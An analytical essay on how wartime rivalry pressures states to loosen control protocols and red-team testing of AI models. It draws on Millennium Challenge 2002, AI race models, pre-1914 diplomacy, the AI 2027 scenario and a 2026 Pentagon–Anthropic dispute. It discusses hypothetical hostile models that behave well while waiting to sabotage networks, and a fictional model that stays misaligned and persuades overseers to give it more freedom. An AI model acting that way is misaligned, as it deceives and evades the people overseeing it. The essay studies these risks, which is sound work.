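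Van Riper had a personal interest in how people judged his performance, but U.S. Joint Forces Command, which organised the exercise, confirmed his main complaint. It concluded in its report that the controllers had eventually constrained Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the script ensured a Blue victory. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* accepts that the organisers rigged the result and asks whether they learned anything from it.

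### The case for restoring the fleet

The organisers had good reasons to continue. Besides the main concept, they had 20 other initiatives to assess, including a system for planning operations while troops were on their way. Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise landings and were available only at scheduled times. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that reviving a force that "died" on the first day would yield 13 more days of experiments instead of leaving it idle.

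Pace's argument justifies restoring the ships but not scripting the rest of the fight. The controllers could have recorded the defeat, restored the fleet and let Red fight freely again, while the live troops practised their landings separately. The command would then have learned whether Blue could adapt to Van Riper's tactics.

U.S. Joint Forces Command called Millennium Challenge 2002 the "most extensive and realistic assessment" of its concepts so far. In an interview reprinted in *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025), Van Riper said he was angry that the military had in a sense wasted $250 million, but angrier that it was giving an unvalidated idea to forces that would have to use it.

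### What makes a red-team result credible

A red team needs freedom to choose how and when to attack. Some limits are unavoidable, since the state would not let its red team disable a real air-defence network in wartime. But the results should list as untested every attack that the rules excluded. If Millennium Challenge had followed this practice, its report could not have counted Blue's safe arrival in the Gulf as a success.

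Test conditions also have to resemble those in which people will rely on the protocol. During Millennium Challenge, Blue fired 67 more of one type of advanced missile than would have existed in 2007 even if production had begun a year early. Van Riper warned that nobody should draw any conclusion from the success of Blue's missile defences. The state at war could make a similar mistake by testing its protocol with rested reviewers who know a test is under way. It would learn more by adding the red team's repairs to the 1,000 that reviewers see on an ordinary day, without warning them, provided someone removes the added repairs before they reach a live network.

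Independent testing matters because many results need interpretation. At Millennium Challenge, the command developing the concept also ran the exercise and decided how many ships had sunk. AI developers now commission some outside reviews, but they may keep considerable power over them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR, a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, but the reviewers had only the company's own report to work from.

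Everyone should also agree beforehand on the consequences of a failure. Van Riper thought the verbs in the planning documents for Millennium Challenge, such as "develop" and "demonstrate", were about conducting the exercise, not judging the concepts. No result clearly obliged the command to change or abandon the idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's tests for biological threats, asking what higher score would have crossed the company's next threshold. The state at war could set a rule that if more than 2 of the red team's 60 repairs get through, the model loses access to the systems that carry orders to fire until the protocol passes a new test.

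### When time is short

The red team's freedom to attack would probably be the first of these conditions to be lost. A commander would have to explain cancelling a test, but could give the red team one week instead of three and still report that the protocol had passed. At Millennium Challenge, the red team lost its freedom in small steps, most of them for practical reasons such as a lack of staff at night.

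A shorter test is also easier to pass. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the protocol has a serious flaw, and that the red team has a 5 per cent chance each day of finding it.

| | One-week test | Three-week test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a flaw that exists | 30% | 66% |
| Chance that the protocol passes | 85% | 67% |
| Chance of a flaw despite a pass | 41% | 25% |

The shorter test saves two weeks and is more likely to give commanders the answer they want, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the protocol works. Leaders who see only the word "passed" may not notice the difference. Even before a war starts, institutions can lose the capacity to test, as when the Pentagon sharply cut the staff of its testing office in 2025.

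The duty to act on failure may last until the red team finds a serious problem. It would then be hardest to fulfill, because the state would have to restrict a model its commanders had already begun to depend on. Testing might become more realistic in a war, since the red team could study real attacks and overworked reviewers. It would probably also become less independent, because outsiders need time to get security clearances and learn how the system works.

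### When the model or its task changes

A small change can make an old test misleading. Before the Second World War, the US Navy tested how deep its Mark 14 torpedo ran with a practice head lighter than the live warhead. In combat, the heavier torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep, and many passed harmlessly under their targets. Submarine crews complained, but the bureau that had developed the torpedo tended to blame them. In June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had his crews fire torpedoes through a fishing net and measured their depth from the holes. The bureau acknowledged the problem that August.

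AI models change much faster than torpedoes. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow.

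An upgrade can also make a testing method unreliable. If peralice's tentative figures are right, developers who had learned from Fable 5.1 that obvious tests were good enough would have been wrong to rely on them for Fable 5.2. A control evaluation is less exposed to this problem, but a red team that was a fair stand-in for the old model may be too weak to represent the new one.

A passing test result may no longer be valid when the task changes, even if the model stays the same. Reviewers who noticed harmful network repairs in a red-team test might still miss a supply plan that leaves one brigade short of fuel. They would need different skills to notice it, and the harm might not appear until the brigade ran out.

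The state could match the amount of retesting to the size of the change. It might repeat a few of the red team's best attacks after a minor update, and run a full evaluation for a new version or a more dangerous task. During a full evaluation, the old version could continue its existing work under the protocol that had already passed, so the state would go without only the new version's improvements.

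## Why rivalry creates pressure to loosen restraint

While a red team tests the new version of a model, commanders under attack have to keep working with the old one. They may come to see the protocol as something that helps the enemy. The argument that rivalry wears down restraint has five premises:

1. Restraint costs a faction speed or capability.
2. A close rival makes that cost harder to bear.
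3. Leaders see the threat from the rival more clearly than the threat from their partner.
4. They take a period without visible harm as proof of safety.
5. Loosening is hard to reverse once operations depend on it.

If all five hold, a long war will probably loosen a control protocol even if nobody ever decides to abandon it.

### What restraint costs

The drawbacks of restraint are easy to see in the earlier examples. The state at war may leave hundreds of repairs waiting each day, and South Korea faced Soviet-made tanks in 1950 with none of its own.

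One objection is that unreliable systems can also cause a country to lose a war. Torpedoes that ran under their targets, for example, made American submarines less effective. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that developers may need at least some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world.

This objection is a good one where faults show up in use. Submarine crews, for example, could tell that their torpedoes had missed. But a control protocol guards against a model that works well until it has a reason not to, so a commander who drops the protocol may notice only that repairs are faster.

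States at war have also tolerated a lot of unreliability. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races for risky technologies, note that aviation accidents killed more than 15,000 people in the United States during the Second World War, while the armed forces were rapidly adopting new aircraft. The United States still won the war. But those accidents happened one at a time over several years, so engineers and pilots could learn from them, whereas the copies of a hostile model could all act on the same day.

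A stronger objection is that betrayal does the most damage in wartime. A hostile model could wait for an enemy offensive and then disable a network, which might lose the battle. War therefore increases both the benefits and the drawbacks of restraint, so anyone who argues that rivalry creates pressure to loosen it has to explain why leaders would give more weight to the drawbacks.

### A close rival

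A state with a long lead can be cautious. The invented figures below compare a state whose rival is far behind with one whose rival is close. They assume the protocol works, so a hostile model does no harm while the protocol is in force.

| | Distant rival | Close rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of victory with the protocol | 80% | 50% |
| Chance without it, if the model is loyal | 82% | 60% |
| Chance without it, if the model is hostile | 10% | 10% |
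| Dropping it helps if the chance of hostility is below | 3% | 20% |

A state that thinks there is a 10 per cent chance its model is hostile would keep the protocol when facing the distant rival and drop it when facing the close one, even though it has learned nothing new about the model.

In the table, betrayal matters only as a cause of defeat, but a government might reasonably think that losing control of its most capable model would be worse than losing the war. Suppose it values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and betrayal at −1, and expects a hostile model to succeed if unrestrained. When facing the close rival, it would then drop the protocol only if it put the chance that its model was hostile below about 6 per cent. Officials may not reason this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging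 behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever levels of safety the losers chose.

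A high *µ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Take two teams with capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and suppose that each knows the other's. If the stronger team chooses a safety of *s*, the weaker one can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Or it can win by choosing a safety slightly below *s* − 0.2, which is worth almost *s* − 0.2. Letting the stronger team win is at least as good if

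*s* − 0.2 ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ 0.2/*e*.

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so halving the lead can halve the safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity at 1, the stronger team can maintain a safety of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity at 0.5, it can maintain 0.4, and the chance falls to 60 per cent.

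The next table gives the average chance of disaster across all the capabilities the teams might have, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas and *µ* set to 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
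| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In every row, more enmity makes a disaster more likely. More teams do too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk then falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

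More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing, even about themselves. This result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead assumes that a better performance only makes victory more likely. It finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. In this model, public information is riskier than private information only if small leads are very likely to decide the race.

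The state at war believes that its enemy is two months behind, and that kind of information leads states to take less care over safety. Reliable news that the gap was two years would probably make it more careful. War also pushes enmity towards 1, the level at which a team thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider higher levels, at which a team would prefer the disaster, but some wartime leaders might feel that way.

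### Whether safer technology leads to greater risks

Stafford and colleagues examine whether states take greater risks with a dangerous technology once it becomes safer. In their model, two states compete to deploy the technology, and a disaster would harm both. Each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better.

In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. Both states always deploy the most powerful version if it carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. Above 17 per cent, the state that is behind may hold back. Above 20 per cent, the leader may wait too, and if its rival catches up, both may choose the weaker version. Reducing the risk from just above 17 per cent to just below it would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because the state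 that is behind would no longer hold back.

Larger safety improvements reduce the overall risk. Small ones are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. A control protocol therefore probably improves safety for a state already at war. But in peacetime, the same protocol might lead a cautious government to use a model it would otherwise have left alone, much as coded locks made it easier to send more nuclear weapons to Europe.

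The same research suggests that when enmity is high, a state that is behind but can still win may take more risks than one that has drawn level, because taking risks gives it the best chance of winning. The closest race may therefore not be the most dangerous. In the example, the enemy is behind, so it may drop its own protocols first. The leading state's intelligence services might then cite this as a reason to drop theirs.

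Some experimental evidence supports this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race in pairs. In each round a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but added to their risk of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, although the statistical evidence was weaker. The researchers found these patterns in data from 338 participants after the hypotheses they had planned to test failed. The patterns are plausible but need a new experiment to confirm them.

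### A danger both sides share

Rivals might restrain themselves if they feared the same disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the leader pauses at some point to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last.

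Gan (2026) is less hopeful in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's model, three competing companies pass through a dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, and a common rule on research would extend that period to 69 months. A company that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than the rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan takes some of the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

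The two models differ partly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, while Gan's companies each choose a fixed share of computing power for research. Mutual restraint seems to need the ability to respond to a rival. States at war hide almost everything, and Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a time, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

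A disaster may not harm both sides either. If the suspected model sabotaged the state's networks during an offensive, the enemy would welcome it, so the enemy has no reason to slow down for the state's sake. But the state would bear the whole loss, which is a good reason to keep its own protocol whatever the enemy does.

### A visible rival and a hidden partner

Generals can show leaders photographs of enemy troops and estimates of when the enemy's AI will catch up, while experts who distrust their own side's model may have only a few odd results to show, each of which could have an innocent explanation. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers a small parallel. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often players chose unsafe development. Players seem to have responded more to their opponent's last move than to the risk.

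A vivid threat can also be false. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, some worry remained until after the first test in July 1945. The United States pressed on partly because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The German project was far behind, and Albert Einstein, who had helped to alert the American government, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known this. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, but by then the United States had nearly finished the weapon and was still at war with Japan.

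Many rulers, however, have feared their own side more than the enemy. When Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980, he had organised Iraq's army largely to prevent a coup. He promoted officers for their loyalty, rotated successful commanders and made them ask Baghdad's permission for decisions they should have made themselves. The army fought poorly as a result, yet he kept many of these restraints for years.

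Saddam's restrictions on his generals are the best evidence against the premise, because they show a leader accepting heavy losses to guard against a partner. But Saddam had taken part in coups himself, and no government has comparable experience of betrayal by an AI model. He also gave his generals more freedom in 1986, after Iran had captured the Faw peninsula and defeat seemed possible. Loosening control worked in that case, since the army retook Faw two years later and did not turn on him.

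### Months without visible harm

Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets from several earlier flights. Managers judged the damage acceptable because those flights had returned safely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot gives a player little reason to feel safe about the next.

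A good record is still evidence, and West Germany's neighbours were right to consider its decades of peaceful conduct when they relaxed its arms limits. But it is hard to judge how much a record proves. If the chance of disaster were 20 per cent each month, there would be about a 7 per cent chance of getting through a year without one. If the monthly chance were 5 per cent, that would rise to 54 per cent. Twelve quiet months are therefore good evidence that the monthly risk is below 20 per cent, but they do little to rule out a risk of 5 per cent, which would still be alarming.

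These figures are based on the assumption that the risk is steady, which may not be true of a hostile model. Such a model could behave perfectly for a year because it was waiting to act.

War also makes a model's record harder to interpret. When a network fails in peacetime, people look for a fault in their own systems, but during a war they will probably blame the enemy, and they will often be right. They could therefore mistake sabotage by the state's own model for an enemy attack and leave it off the model's record.

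### Dependence

The state could intend to loosen its protocol for only a month, but in that time it might move its reviewers to other urgent work, and commanders would start planning operations around faster repairs. To restore the old rule, the state would then have to find or train reviewers and slow operations that already depended on the faster repairs. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has let Agent-4 run much of its daily work, including its defence against Chinese hackers, by the time anyone presents a case against Agent-4.

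Governments do sometimes reverse course even when it is inconvenient. In 2011 the US Air Force grounded its F-22 fighters for more than four months because pilots had shown symptoms of oxygen shortage. It could do so because it had other fighters and the country was not under attack. The symptoms were also clear evidence of a fault, which the experts who suspect the model may not have. Dependence therefore makes loosening hard to reverse mainly when there is no substitute and no obvious sign of harm, which is roughly the state's position in the example.

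### Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1879 to 1913

The alliance between Germany and Austria-Hungary, which Chancellor Otto von Bismarck signed in 1879, provides a longer-term test of the argument. Each empire promised to help the other if Russia attacked, but neither had to support a war that its partner started.

Bismarck used this limit to hold Austria-Hungary back in the Balkans, where it competed with Russia. He had told the German parliament in 1876 that Germany's interest there was not worth the bones of a single Pomeranian soldier. When a crisis over Bulgaria brought Austria-Hungary and Russia close to war in the later 1880s, he made clear to Vienna that Germany would not fight for Austrian ambitions there. He also signed a secret treaty with Russia in 1887, which gave Germany another partner if Vienna was displeased. In February 1888 Germany and Austria-Hungary published the text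 of their treaty, so anyone could see that it was defensive.

After Bismarck fell from power in 1890, his successors let Germany's treaty with Russia lapse, and by 1894 Russia had allied with France. Austria-Hungary became Germany's only dependable great-power ally.

The limit on German help weakened without any change to the treaty's text. In January 1909, during a crisis over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wrote to his Austrian counterpart that Germany would mobilise if Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia and Russia intervened. In March, Germany pressed Russia to accept the annexation and Russia gave way, so German leaders had backed a dangerous step without coming to harm.

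Germany could still restrain its ally. Serbia gained territory in the Balkan War that began in October 1912, and Austria-Hungary considered attacking Serbia. In an interview on the Cambridge Blog, the historian John Röhl argues that Germany had already decided to support Austria-Hungary if an attack led to war with Russia. On 8 December 1912 the threat of British intervention deterred the Germans at the last minute. On 11 December they withdrew their support, and Austria-Hungary held back.

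A powerful opponent does not always create pressure to loosen restraint. In Röhl's account, Britain threatened to fight if the allies took the step, so restraint was the safer choice for Germany. The AI example is different because keeping a protocol may cause the state to lose, and dropping it would not provoke the enemy to attack.

In the summer of 1913, German leaders again advised Austria against attacking Serbia. That October, however, Emperor Wilhelm II supported an Austrian ultimatum demanding that Serbian troops leave Albania. Serbia complied, and for the second time in five years German backing had brought Austria a success without a war.

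### The assurance of July 1914

On 28 June 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A week later, Austro-Hungarian envoys met Wilhelm and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. Bethmann Hollweg assured them that Germany would support its ally whatever it decided to do about Serbia, a promise historians call the blank cheque.

Germany's promise to support Austria-Hungary rested on several mistakes, according to *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary* (Mulligan, 2015). German leaders thought that Austria-Hungary would strike at once and present Europe with a fait accompli. They also thought that Russia was not ready for a general war, and that the tsar would not defend a state that had allegedly sheltered the assassins of a royal heir. But Austria-Hungary did not deliver its ultimatum until 23 July or declare war until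 28 July.

By then Russia seemed likely to fight, and Bethmann Hollweg and Wilhelm tried to amend their promise. Wilhelm suggested that the Austrians stop in Belgrade and negotiate. Bethmann Hollweg sent urgent warnings to Vienna, but Moltke was urging the Austrians to mobilise against Russia. The attempt failed. Austria-Hungary had committed itself to a war relying on the earlier assurance, and it was now getting conflicting advice from Berlin.

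Germany may have given the assurance because it feared losing its ally. The historian Manfried Rauchensteiner argues in *The First World War* that Berlin had become politically dependent on Vienna. Germany did not want to be left without its only real ally, so it was willing to interpret the treaty generously despite the danger of a major war. Earlier refusals may have added to this fear. Austrian leaders resented the lack of support during the Balkan Wars, and another refusal might have convinced them that the alliance was useless.

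Other historians put more weight on Germany's own aims. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders were willing to risk a European war, and even wanted one, to make their country dominant. Some emphasise Germany's fear of Russia, whose rearmament programme was due to finish around 1917. Moltke thought war would be better sooner than later. Mulligan writes that Bethmann Hollweg also preferred a European war in 1914 to one several years later, although in early July he did not think one was likely.

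Fear of losing the ally cannot be the whole explanation, because Germany also had only one dependable great-power ally in December 1912 and still restrained it. In July 1914 the Germans also encouraged Vienna to act quickly, which a reluctant supporter would have had less reason to do. Fear of Russia's growing strength better explains the haste, while dependence on Austria-Hungary helps explain why German leaders set no conditions. Both motives came from rivalry, but Fischer's explanation is ambition, which would have been dangerous even without a close rival.

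The case supports some premises better than others. Earlier successes in 1909 and 1913 probably made the risk look smaller, and the attempt to amend the promise shows how quickly a partner's plans can make loosening restraint irreversible. The case gives less support to the premise that German leaders overlooked the danger from their partner, since they knew that an Austrian attack on Serbia could bring in Russia, and some of them accepted that risk.

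If its proposal was refused, an ally such as Austria-Hungary could look for other allies or stop cooperating. As far as anyone knows, an AI model does not become less useful because its users rejected its last proposal, so the pressure to give way would come mainly from the commanders who wanted its help.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

A decision in *AI 2027* brings all five premises together. In October 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company that built it. Some researchers want to stop. They tell the committee that the model may be misaligned, that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that the whole project depends on Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that the Chinese company is only two months behind. A slowdown would give up America's lead unless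 the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute.

The company's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring so that the company can continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model in one version of the story and 6 to 4 to slow down in the other, where investigators find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

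The writers chose both results and wrote both endings from roughly the same starting point, so the vote is not evidence of how a real committee would behave. As a thought experiment, it shows how little may separate the two decisions, since the result reverses if two members change sides. At the 20 per cent break-even point from the close-rival example, a member who put the chance of hostility at 15 per cent would vote to continue, and one who put it at 25 per cent would vote to stop. Two members could differ by that much after reading the same inconclusive memo.

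The compromise also lets doubtful members vote to continue without feeling that they have abandoned safety. In the story, the company makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear, but the model remains misaligned. A month later, Agent-4's more capable successor easily persuades the committee to give it more freedom. The members had already decided that things were probably fine, and nothing bad had happened since.

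By then China is three months behind, and its leader offers major concessions in return for a pause. The company's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" In November they see no reason to stop because they are keeping their lead, although in October they said they could not stop because they might lose it. Anyone who votes to continue because the rival is two months behind should be able to say how far behind it would have to be for them to vote to stop.

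## Military AI safeguards in the 2026 Iran war and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The committee in *AI 2027* is fictional, but American officials did make decisions about AI safeguards just before and during a war in 2026. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The next day the US military began bombing Iran, using Claude to help find targets.

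The ban followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Pentagon) over who could set limits on the use of Claude. The Pentagon said it distrusted the company, and neither side claimed that Claude had developed hostile goals. The case is therefore direct evidence about usage limits and testing, but only indirect evidence about control protocols.

### Usage limits, testing and control

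A developer's usage limits restrict how customers may use a model, and testing before deployment checks whether the model is good enough for a task. Of these safeguards, only control protocols are designed for cases where the model itself may be hostile.

The state at war could have any of these without the others. The model's developer might forbid the state to let the model fire weapons, and the state's testers might find that 98 per cent of the model's network repairs work. Neither the ban nor the test result would stop a hostile model that was waiting to act.

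Usage limits are restrictions that an AI's maker places on the user, while a control protocol is a way for the user to restrict the model itself. The Pentagon could therefore have rejected every limit Anthropic proposed and still kept Claude under a strict control protocol, or accepted every limit and had no protection against a hostile model.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, runs software that detects harmful use and sometimes intervenes, and requires users to accept a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, the monitoring software only recorded risk scores. Anthropic could see neither those scores nor the Pentagon's requests, and it had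 no technical means of enforcing its policy.

The policy was therefore a form of influence, like the notes the United States exchanged with Chiang Kai-shek in 1954. Training is closer to a built-in limit, because a model may refuse a task even if the contract allows it.

### The strategy of January 2026

Hegseth set deadlines that reflected his preference for speed over alignment. The strategy he sent to commanders on 9 January required the Department of War to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

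Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". His list of possible "blockers" included policies on testing, evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech that month, quoted by Air University, he said the Pentagon now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

A 30-day deadline leaves little time for difficult tests. If contracts, security approval and installation took 20 days, a red team would have only 10 days for testing. With a 5 per cent chance each day of finding a serious flaw, as in the earlier example, it would have a 40 per cent chance of finding the flaw in that time, compared with 79 per cent over the full 30 days. The Pentagon could begin testing before a public release, but only if the supplier gave it early access.

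Officials also had to report monthly on how fast they were deploying AI. Hegseth asked for measures of usage and mission impact, and said future funding would depend mainly on those results. He did not ask for a comparable count of errors or failed tests, though a good measure of mission impact might capture some of them.

In the same memorandum, Hegseth called for models without usage restrictions that might prevent lawful military uses, and gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" terms to the department's AI contracts.

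### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

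In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit every lawful use. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also thought surveillance law was out of date because AI makes possible things that legislators never considered, so a promise to obey the law would not have answered his concern.

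Amodei accepted that the military, not a company, makes military decisions. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier must not be able to limit military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of the restrictions. A commander might not have time to call during an operation, or the company might refuse.

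Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael wrote that the episode had raised concerns that the software might stop working.

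Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, also defended the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because this leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

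During the Cold War, the United States insisted on this kind of control over its allies' use of American nuclear weapons. The allies accepted this partly because they had no other source for most of those weapons, whereas the Pentagon had other sources of AI. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. In terms of Fang and colleagues' game, the Pentagon would lose little value by ignoring its partner's advice, or at least Hegseth thought so.

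It is unclear how much the two restrictions would have limited the Pentagon in practice. That month, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that was true, the two sides were arguing mainly about who should decide and what the Pentagon might want later.

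### The ban and the designation

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. He also raised the possibility of declaring the company essential to national security and compelling it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump announced his ban, which gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

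Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He described the model as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language, saying they were very close to an agreement.

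Michael's memorandum comes closer than any other part of the dispute to the problem of an untrusted model. He described a capable system that might appear to work and then turn against its user, although he expected the maker to be the cause. A control protocol could have addressed the danger whatever its cause.

### Claude in the Iran campaign

The armed forces used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a planning tool built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Palantir added Claude to the system in late 2024. Commanders could then ask for types of target, such as missile batteries, and get a list ranked by importance. After an attack, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list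 within minutes.

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, according to a Washington Post report carried in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

These counts do not show how much Claude contributed. Palantir's documentation lists generative AI as only one of six basic capabilities, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the Pentagon also credited Grok, a model from Musk's AI company, with helping to deliver 2,000 strikes in 96 hours. Planners had probably also prepared many targets before the war.

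Claude remained in use despite the ban. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that it had become too important to remove. Sources told the Post that the Pentagon would not phase Claude out before finding a replacement, according to Responsible Statecraft.

Use of Maven grew sharply during the campaign. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next. Peak daily use, measured in tokens (the fragments of text a language model reads and writes), rose to about 45 times its earlier level. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said his biggest fear had shifted from the adversary to whether the department could keep up with demand, especially for computing power.

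### People who check targets

Stanley said the department was testing its AI carefully and that a person always analysed the situation before a decision. He argued that people and machines both make mistakes, so each should check the other. But the speed of the campaign made it harder to know how much a person could check.

Tech Brew reports that target identification needed about 2,000 intelligence analysts during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and apparently about 20 in Iran. If those 20 worked 12-hour shifts and split 1,000 targets equally, each target would get a little over 14 minutes of one person's time. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) say in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Maven has since reached 5,000 targets a day, which would leave less than 3 minutes for each. The real figures could be quite different, because other officers also review targets and may have done so before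 the war. But if the same staff handle targets faster, they must either spend less time on each one or skip some.

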